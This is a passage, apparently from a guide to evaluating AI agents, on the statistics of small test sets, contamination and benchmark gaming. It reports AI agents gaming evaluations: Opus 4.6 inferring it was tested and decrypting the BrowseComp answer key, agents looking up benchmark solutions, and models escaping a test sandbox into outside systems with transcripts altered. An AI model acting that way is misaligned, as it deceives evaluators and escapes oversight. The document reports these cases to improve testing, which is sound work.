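| 50 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

The shortfall was smaller on data from real evaluations, where the t interval had 91.8% coverage with 30 tasks. The Wilson interval was barely wider on average, so a small team has little reason to use anything else for a single pass rate.

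No interval corrects for how the team chose its tasks. If the shop took its tasks from complaints, the 52% to 83% interval applies to the kind of requests that lead to complaints, and the agent may do much better on ordinary ones.

### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose the agent with 21 passes is A, and another agent, B, passes 17 of the same 30 tasks. B's Wilson interval runs from 39% to 73% and overlaps with A's. But comparing the two intervals ignores that both agents attempted the same tasks, some of which are easy for any agent and some hard. Miller recommends subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task, which removes much of the variation due to task difficulty.

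| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 14 | 7 |
| A fails | 3 | 6 |

The 20 tasks on which the agents agree don't help the shop decide which is better. If the agents were equally good, each of the other ten would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often ten tosses would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3, in either direction:

$$p=\frac{2}{2^{10}}\left[\binom{10}{7}+\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}\right]=\frac{352}{1024}\approx 0.34.$$

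Two equal agents would therefore produce a gap like this about one time in three. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if p is below 0.05. The next table lists the smallest wins that meet that standard.

| Tasks only B passes | Tasks only A must pass | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.04 |

A and B would disagree on some tasks even if they were the same agent. When Liu and Han reran unchanged setups on hard coding tasks, the result changed on a median of 13% of tasks, which would be about four in 30.

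A p-value of 0.34 doesn't show that the agents are equal either. A leads by 13 points, and Miller's standard error for the paired difference is about 10 points, so an approximate 95% interval runs from B being 7 points better to A being 34 points better. If the two agents cost the same and the shop has to choose today, A is the better guess. If A costs twice as much, the shop should run more tests before paying for it.

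### How many tasks a difference needs

A team can estimate the size of the test before running it. It needs to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and the *power*, which is the chance that the test will detect a difference of that size if it exists. For two agents with pass rates p₁ and p₂, each tested once on its own set of tasks, a 5% significance level and 80% power require

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

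tasks per agent. Telling 70% from 80% takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16)/0.01, or about 290.

Running both agents on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. The expression in square brackets becomes d − δ², where d is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree. If they disagree on 20% of tasks, about 150 tasks are enough. If they disagree on 38%, as two unrelated agents with these pass rates would, the shop still needs 290. Pairing therefore helps most when the shop compares two versions of one agent, which tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

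Detecting small differences requires very large tests. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9, when its stated assumptions give 1/12. Correcting this lowers the figure to about 730, which is still far more than most private sets contain.

Grading errors further increase the number of tasks needed. The shop's model grader accepted 95% of good runs and 45% of bad ones, so an improvement from 80% to 90% looked like one from 85% to 90%. In an unpaired test, detecting the improvement would take about 200 tasks with a perfect grader and about 680 with this one.

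Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks, on the assumption that early changes have large effects. The same formula partly supports this.

| Real change in pass rate | Tasks per agent, unpaired |
|---|---|
| 40% to 80% | 20 |
| 40% to 70% | 40 |
| 40% to 60% | 95 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,530 |

If the agent fails most refund tasks because its instructions misdescribe the refund tool, correcting them could easily double its pass rate, and 20 tasks would usually reveal that. Later changes have smaller effects. Once the agent passes 70% of tasks, a change that fixes three tasks in 30 and breaks none gives a p-value of 0.25, so a task set that was large enough in the first month may be too small by the third.

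The argument also assumes that the real effect is large, and the team doesn't know whether it is. Luck could easily have produced even A's 13-point lead. A small set of tasks is still useful for finding out why the agent fails. If the team sees in the transcripts that the new tool blocked a $90 refund on a $40 kettle, it doesn't need a significance test to know that the check works on that request.

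### More tasks or more repeats?

Miller separates the variation between tasks from the variation between trials of the same task. If an agent attempts each of n tasks K times, the square of the standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where x is the agent's chance of passing a given task, Var(x) measures how much that chance differs between tasks, and E[σ²] is the average variation between trials of the same task. Repeats reduce only the second term. New tasks reduce both.

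Miller's example assumes that the chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Under that assumption, the shop would get these standard errors:

| Plan | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 1 trial each | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 tasks, 4 trials each | 120 | 6.5 points |
| 30 tasks, 10 trials each | 300 | 5.8 points |
| 60 tasks, 2 trials each | 120 | 5.3 points |
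| 120 tasks, 1 trial each | 120 | 4.6 points |

A total of 120 runs gives the most precise estimate when each run uses a different task. In this example, running each of the 30 tasks four times instead of once halves the variance of the estimate. Even unlimited repeats would remove only two-thirds of it, leaving a standard error of 5.3 points. A few repeats can still be worthwhile, because a run may cost only a few cents, while a new task may take an afternoon to create.

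The best number of repeats depends on the agent. A second trial of a task adds nothing if the agent gets the same result every time, but it is worth as much as a new task if the agent has the same chance of passing every task. A pilot with three or four trials per task will show roughly where the shop's agent falls between these extremes.

The shop should average each task's trials first and then calculate the standard error from the 30 averages. Treating the 120 trials as 120 separate tasks would give a standard error of 4.6 points instead of the correct 6.5.

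Setting the temperature to zero isn't a good way to save on repeats. Miller considers a model that answers true/false questions, with its chance of a correct answer again spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is certain to pass or fail each question. This removes the variance between trials but triples the variance between questions, which repeats can't reduce. It can also change the average score. If the chances are spread evenly between one-third and 100%, the average rises from 67% to 75%, although the model will do no better when used at its normal temperature.

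Repeats matter more when the question is about particular tasks. The regression test for the plain $40 refund doesn't have to represent a larger pool of tasks, and only more trials of it can show how reliably the agent handles that refund.

### Related tasks

The formulas so far assume independent tasks. Suppose the shop's 30 tasks come from ten incidents, with three versions of each, such as refunds of $90, $80 and $70 that should all have been $40. An agent that fails one version will probably fail the others, so the second and third versions each add less information than a task from a new incident.

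Miller corrects for this with a *clustered* standard error. For each group, it squares the total of the amounts by which the tasks' scores differ from the average, s̄, and adds the results:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}D_g^2},\qquad D_g=\sum_{t\in g}(s_t-\bar s).$$

Here g is a group, t is a task within it and D is the group's total. If related tasks tend to pass or fail together, their differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error rises. In the extreme case where the agent gets the same result on all three versions, a 70% pass rate has a standard error of 14.5 points instead of 8.4, the same as if there were ten tasks.

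The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and correcting for this tripled the standard error for one of Anthropic's models, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 maths problems into several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions, so the shop would write "30 tasks from 10 incidents". Even the clustered formula is unreliable with so few groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that it failed to give correct coverage on small data. A simple alternative is to keep one task per incident for comparisons and use the other versions for debugging.

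### What a run of successes can hide

Suppose the agent handles the plain $40 refund correctly in 30 runs out of 30. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − f)³⁰. This falls to 5% when f is 9.5%, so a failure rate of about 10% is still plausible. After n runs without a failure, this upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. (The Wilson interval gave 11% because it also allows for error in the other direction.) At a 10% failure rate, a shop with 500 refunds a month would get about 50 wrong.

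The shop would need about 300 runs without a failure to bring the limit down to 1%. Repeating a task four times is common, but four successes in four trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53% on that task.

Language models with excellent average scores can still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model tried them repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and could succeed at least once in every family. Those five averaged 85.8% on a stricter form of pass^k, which required them to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding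 every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These figures may overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. They also left out agents so that tools and harnesses wouldn't affect the results. The kettle shop can still use the design by writing several versions of an important request and reporting how often the agent handles all of them. The customer might give the order number first, misspell the product or ask for the refund in the second message.

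### Stopping a test early

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calculates that one regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming 100 runs for each of 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run. AgentAssay is an open-source tool that tries to reach a verdict with fewer runs.

An agent passes if the whole Wilson interval for its success rate is at or above a chosen threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. The agent passes only after about 200 runs, when the lower end reaches 85%.

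AgentAssay can save runs by using a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after every run. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent still passes 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12, to a running total, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.69, so one failure cancels out about six successes. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop, the agent passes the test if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it reaches +2.89.

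These limits account for the repeated checks. A team that keeps checking an ordinary test and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will get false alarms more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance for one.

By AgentAssay's formulas, this test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for the 80% case, which doesn't match the formula.) A fixed-length test would need about 100 runs, roughly twice as many.

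Bhardwaj reports a larger saving from experiments with five models on shopping, customer support and coding scenarios, which took 7,605 runs and cost $227. In the part that compared testing methods, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, a saving of 78%. But every run passed, so the test's running total changed by the same amount each time and the test always stopped at the same point. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs to pass. The experiment also couldn't show how well the method detects a drop in the pass rate, because there was none. Tests with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation.

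AgentAssay also summarises each transcript as a "fingerprint" of features such as its length and structure. Bhardwaj reports that comparing fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while comparing pass/fail results detected them 0% of the time. But the pass rate hadn't dropped, so the pass/fail comparison had nothing to detect, and a change in length may be harmless. The tool's "100%" saving comes from analysing stored transcripts, which Bhardwaj acknowledges can't show how a new version of an agent will behave. The runs were also very short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, so the results may not carry over to long agent tasks.

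A team that gives each task its own verdict faces another problem. If an unchanged agent has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of 50 independent tasks, the chance of at least one is 92%. AgentAssay applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. (Trying many versions of an agent and keeping the best one creates a similar bias.)

### Running part of a large test set

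A team with a large test set can run only some of the tasks after each change, instead of reducing the number of trials. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes using old transcripts to choose the tasks.

Their method starts with one or more past runs of the full set. It groups the tasks by how many of those runs passed them, so that the subset keeps the same mix of easy and hard tasks. It removes words that reveal the result, such as "passed", from the transcripts and converts each transcript into a list of numbers, so that similar transcripts have similar lists. It then selects the tasks in each group whose lists are closest to the group's average.

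The researchers tested this on 31,779 transcripts from 58 runs of coding agents. They chose each subset using earlier runs, then measured how far its pass rate on later runs was from the full set's. The table shows the results for 10% subsets when the model or its settings changed but the harness stayed the same.

| How the tasks were chosen | Median error | Largest error, typical draw | Largest error, unlucky draw |
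|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.3 points | 13.8 points | 22.4 points |
| At random within groups | 5.0 points | 9.6 points | 15.9 points |
| Closest to each group's average | 4.3 points | 8.6 points | 8.6 points |

(An unlucky draw is one at the 95th percentile. The last method always picks the same tasks from the same history, so luck in the draw doesn't affect it.)

Most of the improvement in median error comes from grouping tasks by past results, which needs only a spreadsheet. Using the transcripts mainly protects against an unrepresentative sample. In one case, random selection within groups picked 12 tasks that the agent had all passed, although its pass rate on the full set was 43%. The transcript method picked tasks with a pass rate of 42%.

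A 10% subset used about 10% of the tokens, which would cut the total for six full runs from 3.44 billion to about 345 million. But its estimate of the full score had a median error of about 4 points, so a small drop on the subset may not reflect a drop on the full set. Ayyad and colleagues didn't measure how often subsets caught regressions. A subset also can't be more informative about future work than the full set, and choosing typical tasks may leave out rare failures.

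The method needs at least one full run, preferably three or more, and new full runs as the agent changes. When the harness changed too, the method's advantage in average error over random selection within groups fell to 3% at this subset size and disappeared in larger subsets. All the tasks were code repairs, so the results may not apply to customer service. The tests also used sets of at least 250 tasks, so a 10% subset contained at least 25. If the kettle shop has 40 tasks, a 10% subset would contain only four, so it should run all 40.

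## How does contamination affect public and private tests?

A well-built test with plenty of tasks can still give a misleading score if the agent has had access to the questions or answers. Testers call this contamination. The model may have learned the material in training, or the agent may find it during the test, for example by searching the web. A team can cut off the agent's web access, but it can't remove what the model learned in training and can rarely check what that included.

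### What a model remembers from training

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured how leaked test data affects the scores of models trained to detect security flaws in code. The researchers added between 20% and 100% of the test set to the training data, and scores rose almost in line with the share added. But each model went through its training data ten times. A commercial model may be trained on a leaked task only once, among far more text, so the effect on its score could be smaller.

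Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, but the model's output sometimes reveals what was in it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test, with their answers. One programming problem it wrote included a typo from the original, "examble".

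The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it along with the reference answer. By this measure, 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had leaked into ERNIE, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When they marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The adjusted score is probably too low, since ERNIE could have answered some of the leaked questions without having seen them. But ERNIE may also have memorised questions that it didn't reproduce, which this measure would miss.

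Evidence about agents is less direct. *Benchleaking* describes an earlier study in which Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. It did this in 23% of attempts, and its predecessor never did. In a replication, the newer model did it on 9 of 63 tasks and the older one on 1 of 63. For example, one task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions gave none.

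A model could know typical vocal ranges from music textbooks, so a match like this isn't conclusive. The earlier study found a stronger sign of contamination when it edited a task's instructions to contradict a hidden rule and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following that rule.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had found faulty tests and contamination, and each made the other worse.

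The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, the description of one task for a mathematics library covers only one of the three bugs that its tests check.

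The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly gives 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of it, and the audit didn't examine 362 of the benchmark's tasks.

When a task's tests require something the description doesn't state, an agent that has never seen the original fix should usually fail, but a model that has memorized the fix is much more likely to pass. For example, the hidden tests for one task from Django, a framework for building websites, require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added "edit_only" around version 4.1, and a prediction that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

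GPT-5.2 may have learned about "edit_only" from Django's public release notes without seeing SWE-bench. That knowledge would help with work on Django but not with the kettle shop's private code, which has no release notes on the web. The shop's double-refund task also depended on knowing a specific name until the developers removed the test that called "remaining_balance". A model that had seen the original fix would have known the name, while a model that was better at programming but hadn't seen the fix would have failed.

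OpenAI then looked for contamination in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task, GPT-5 had the description, fix and tests, and questioned each model over 15 turns, adapting its approach to the replies. One judge model labelled how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest examples before publishing them.

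All three models recalled details of some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength.

| Model | What GPT-5 gave it | What it recalled | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | The task's ID | The bug and the exact fix, with line numbers | Strong, because the ID reveals neither |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | The ID and part of the description | The fix, including the right class and function | Weaker, because the description suggests much of the fix |
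| Claude Opus 4.5 | The ID and a summary of the change | A comment and code, word for word | Weaker, because the fix had deleted these lines |

The lines that Opus 4.5 quoted were in the public project before the fix, and any agent that attempts the task can read them. Quoting them shows that the model remembered the project's code, but not necessarily the solution.

OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so the probe can't show how much contamination raised any model's score. OpenAI also had a possible motive to criticize the benchmark because, as The Decoder points out, contamination can make rivals look better. But its evidence includes its own model, and other people can compare the published replies with the real fixes.

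Later scores are hard to explain unless models have some knowledge of what the tests require. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 88.6% of the tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard and failed about 57, so it must have passed at least 25 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers called extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered some fixes or guessed what the tests required, or the reviewers may have been too pessimistic.

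The same probe found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from it word for word. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro until its later audit.

### When an agent finds the answers during the test

An agent with web access can look up a benchmark's solutions instead of remembering them. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search for such cases in old transcripts at CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. Agents had succeeded by looking up a solution in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. The Cybench cases were unevenly spread across models, with three from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from nine others. This unevenness can distort a comparison between two agents even when few runs are affected overall.

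Contamination is much more common when an agent's main job is to search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that answer medical questions by reading web pages. They distinguished search results that link to a copy of the benchmark, pages that contain only the question, and pages that also contain the answer. Only pages with the answer consistently helped the agents.

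On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, one agent opened pages with the answer for about 24% of questions. It got about 95% of these right and 85% of the rest, so leaving out the leaked questions would lower its score from about 87% to 85%. This estimate is rough, because questions with answers online may be easier or harder than the others.

Wang and colleagues estimated the largest inflation at 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. That figure seems too high. They detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The 4% appears to be the gap between the agent's overall score and its score on questions where no suspicious links came up, and those questions may have been harder.

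A high rate of leakage can also have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could have answered most of the leaked questions anyway. The same leaks would raise the score more on a test that was harder for the agent.

### Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

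BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Testers can't cut off web access, because searching is what the benchmark measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first reported a score of 86.81% for a version in which one agent delegates searches to others. In March 2026, Anthropic ran a better check for cheating and found 11 answers that the agents had reached by unintended routes. It blocked the leaks and ran those 11 questions again. The agents still answered eight correctly, and the score fell to 86.57%.

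For the single-agent version, Anthropic found three more such answers and marked them wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Marking answers wrong is simpler, but it assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the question honestly. If Anthropic had marked the 11 multi-agent answers wrong, the multi-agent score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

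The effect on the score was small, but how the model got some of its answers is more worrying. Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. Many precautions against contamination are meant to stop accidents, such as a search that happens to return a leaked answer, and offer less protection against an agent that looks for the answer key.

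### How private tasks leak

Keeping a test private doesn't prevent every kind of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways information about an answer can reach an agent. The examples below apply them to the kettle shop.

| What reaches the agent | Example |
|---|---|
| The task itself | A developer explains the double-refund task and its fix in a blog post |
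| The material behind the task | The shop takes a task from a public payment library, and the library's fix is already online |
| A later event | A task asks which kettle the manufacturer will recall, and the training data includes news of the recall |
| A familiar pattern | A new task closely resembles refund exercises that the model has practised |
| An answer found during the test | The agent finds the fix on the web or in a leftover file |

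Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set closes only the first route. This is slightly too pessimistic, since an agent can't find an answer on the web if nobody has posted it. But many private tasks come from public sources. If the shop copies a bug and its fix from an open-source project, the task is contaminated from the start, even if the shop keeps its version private.

Whether a familiar pattern is a problem depends on what the shop wants to know. Having learned from thousands of similar refunds is fine if the shop wants an agent that handles refunds, but it's a problem if the shop takes the score as evidence that the agent could work out an unfamiliar policy. Angulo and colleagues likewise count prior exposure as contamination only when it lets a system score well without the ability that the tester claims to measure.

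Contamination can also mislead a team that only compares its own results over time. Suppose the shop publishes its double-refund fix, and a model released the following year passes the task for the first time. The model may have passed because it is better at programming or because its training data included the fix.

### What providers do with test data

Running a private test usually means sending its tasks to another company. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of research on closed models, warned that this could contaminate a model if the provider later trained on what researchers had sent. Few published studies have measured this effect. The review documents how researchers used the models, but that evidence can't show whether a provider trained on a particular task or whether the task raised a later model's score.

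A team can at least check the terms that apply to its account. This table combines the published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. GitHub's rules for its coding assistant, Copilot, come from *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

| Service | When the provider may train on the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API and business plans | The customer opts in |
| Anthropic API and work plans | The customer joins a partner programme, opts in or reports material as feedback |
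| Claude on a personal plan, including Claude Code | The user allows it, or Anthropic flags the conversation for a safety review |
| GitHub Copilot on a personal account | The user hasn't opted out |
| GitHub Copilot on an organisation's account | Never, under the customer's data agreement |

(For flagged conversations, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes training models for its safety team.)

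The kettle shop could break its own rules without noticing. A developer might run the held-out tasks in Claude Code on a personal plan that allows training. A tester might click "thumbs down" on a failed trial, which lets Anthropic use the reported material. OpenAI likewise treats feedback in its Playground, a web page for trying out models, as opting in. Changing the privacy settings in ChatGPT doesn't affect Codex's separate setting for training on full coding environments.

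GitHub doesn't train on private repositories in storage. But when someone with a personal account uses Copilot in a private repository, GitHub's terms can allow it to train on the prompts and code snippets from that session. A test task kept in a private repository could therefore leak into training data.

Storage is separate from training. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and it keeps data in its hosted evaluation service until the customer deletes it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't keep prompts and outputs by default, except for certain models that require 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a different default, deletion within 30 days. A team concerned about storage should have the retention terms written into its contract.

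Some customers can arrange for no storage. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes such an arrangement for eligible API customers, but the arrangement doesn't cover the hosted evaluation service. Anthropic requires customers with a similar arrangement to turn storage back on before using certain models. Any outside tool that the agent calls, such as a search service, has its own terms.

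Stored data contaminates a model only if someone trains the model on it, and not every request includes the answer. In a trial of the double-refund task, the provider receives the customer's complaint, the code and the agent's attempt, but not the hidden tests or the reference solution. A model grader might receive both, and a model that checks the task for faults would too. The shop should therefore be most careful about which account it uses for grading and checking.

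### What each defence leaves open

No single precaution covers both memory and lookup, so most teams need several.

| Defence | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the training data | Memory of the task | Web searches and familiar patterns |
| Canary string | Training on files that contain the string | Copies without it, and agents that read the file during a test |
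| Encryption | Accidental collection of the answers | An agent that obtains the key |
| Blocked web access | Looking up answers online | Memory, and answers left in the test environment |
| Rewritten variants | Credit for a memorised answer | Memory of the general solution |
| Regular renewal | Long exposure of the same tasks | Leaks of the new tasks |

**New tasks.** A task's date is useful only if the team knows when the model's training data ends. Anthropic says the public web data in Opus 4.6 ends in May 2025, but it gives no dates for the data it lists from contractors, other businesses and users who opted in. Outsiders can't verify the dates a company does give. The next model's training data may also extend past the task's date, so the team has to check the dates again whenever it changes models.

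A canary string is an unusual piece of text that marks a file as test material, so that model developers can filter the file out of their training data. It works only if they filter for it and every copy keeps the string. Someone who summarises a task in a blog post will probably leave it out. NIST suggests that benchmark developers share written solutions only on request or under some other protection, which depends less on other people's cooperation.

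OpenAI recommends password protection for published test data, which keeps readable answers out of ordinary web collections. The BrowseComp case shows that a capable agent can get past it. Private tests are easier to protect than public benchmarks because nobody outside the team needs to run the grader. The team can keep both the answers and the decryption key on a machine that the agent can't reach.

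To keep agents from finding leaked answers online, testers can block all websites or only those known to carry answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of sites, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript for signs of leaked answers, and checked the flagged ones by hand. A better check later found three cases that this process had missed. Allowing only trusted sources can also let answers through. Valyu, a research agent that seems to rely on such sources, opened no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions but had a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed.

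The shop's support agent doesn't need the web, so the team can block web access completely. The coding agent may need online documentation, and blocking that would make the test less like the real job. The team could allow a short list of sites and review the pages the agent opens. It also has to remove answers from the environment itself, including those in the repository's later history.

Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, models taking a security benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into outside systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, and investigators disagree about whether the break-in reached an answer key. One incident can't show how often this happens, but a team that tests agents on hacking tasks should monitor the test environment's boundary from outside, because the transcripts in this case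 had been altered.

A rewritten variant changes details of a task so that a memorised answer no longer works. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. When *Benchleaking* repeated the comparison between the original tasks and the variants, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Memorisation may explain some of the drop, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

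Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before seeing any scores and reporting results for both the original and changed versions. The kettle shop could change its double-refund task so that the customer paid $65 and has already received $20. The correct refund becomes $45, and the reasoning is no harder. An agent that still refunds $25 is probably repeating an old answer. An agent that handles both versions may still have learned the general fix from a leaked copy, and this test can't detect that. A difference on one or two tasks could also be luck, so the shop should repeat the trials before suspecting contamination.

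Replacing test tasks regularly can reduce contamination, because newer tasks have had less time to spread. Wang and colleagues found leaked answers for about 1% of questions in MedXpertQA, a recent medical test, compared with 24% in the older MedMCQA. Renewing a public benchmark takes a lot of work, but the kettle shop gets new requests every day. It could replace a few tasks each month and run both its current agent and any rival on the new ones, since scores on different tasks aren't comparable. The shop can still use a leaked refund request as a regression test, because it only needs to check that the customer gets the right amount.

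## How are public and private tests gamed?

Gaming a test means raising the score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. This can happen even if the agent has never seen the tasks before. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, and an agent can satisfy the grader without doing the job. A team can also game its own test set by accident if it keeps adjusting its agent to suit those tasks.

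### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten over three months. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs, which suggests that only some developers knew about the option.

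The researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one of their own models to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If a company entered 27 identical copies with the same margin, the best would score about 20 points too high on average.

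Real versions also differ in quality. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may be genuine. A developer has to choose one version to release anyway, and can reasonably choose the one voters prefer. But the published score is biased because it comes from the same votes the developer used to choose the version. Scoring the chosen version on new votes would remove this bias.

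How much companies gained in practice is unclear. Singh and colleagues describe a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Testing private versions also gives a company data, because it receives the requests that visitors send to its models. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. The researchers trained one version of a model without Arena data and another on a mixture containing 70% Arena data. The second version's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the site's requests, was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% for the first, but it did only slightly better on other tasks. This shows that a developer could tune a model to the leaderboard, though not that any company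 did.

The researchers recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

### Choosing the settings

A developer with only one model can still choose the settings that make it look best. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that in tests by Cursor, a company that makes coding software, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 79.5% of SWE-bench Multilingual tasks at low effort and 91.2% at maximum effort. A launch chart that shows a new model at maximum effort and its rival at medium effort is partly comparing settings.

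Independent charts can mix settings too. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows each model at whichever effort setting scored best, and the models ran in different harnesses. Epoch lists the harness and setting in its downloadable data but not on the chart. Taking the best of several settings also favours models with more settings, since each one is another chance at a lucky score.

Developers can also pick a favourable harness. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the same 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling. Inkling's developer could therefore publish either 84.1% or 91.6% for the same model on the same benchmark.

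Two scores can also be reported under the same benchmark's name even if agents could look up the answers in only one of the tests. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports hiding each project's history and blocking access to GitHub for its own results. It warns that the official copies of the tasks may still lack these protections.

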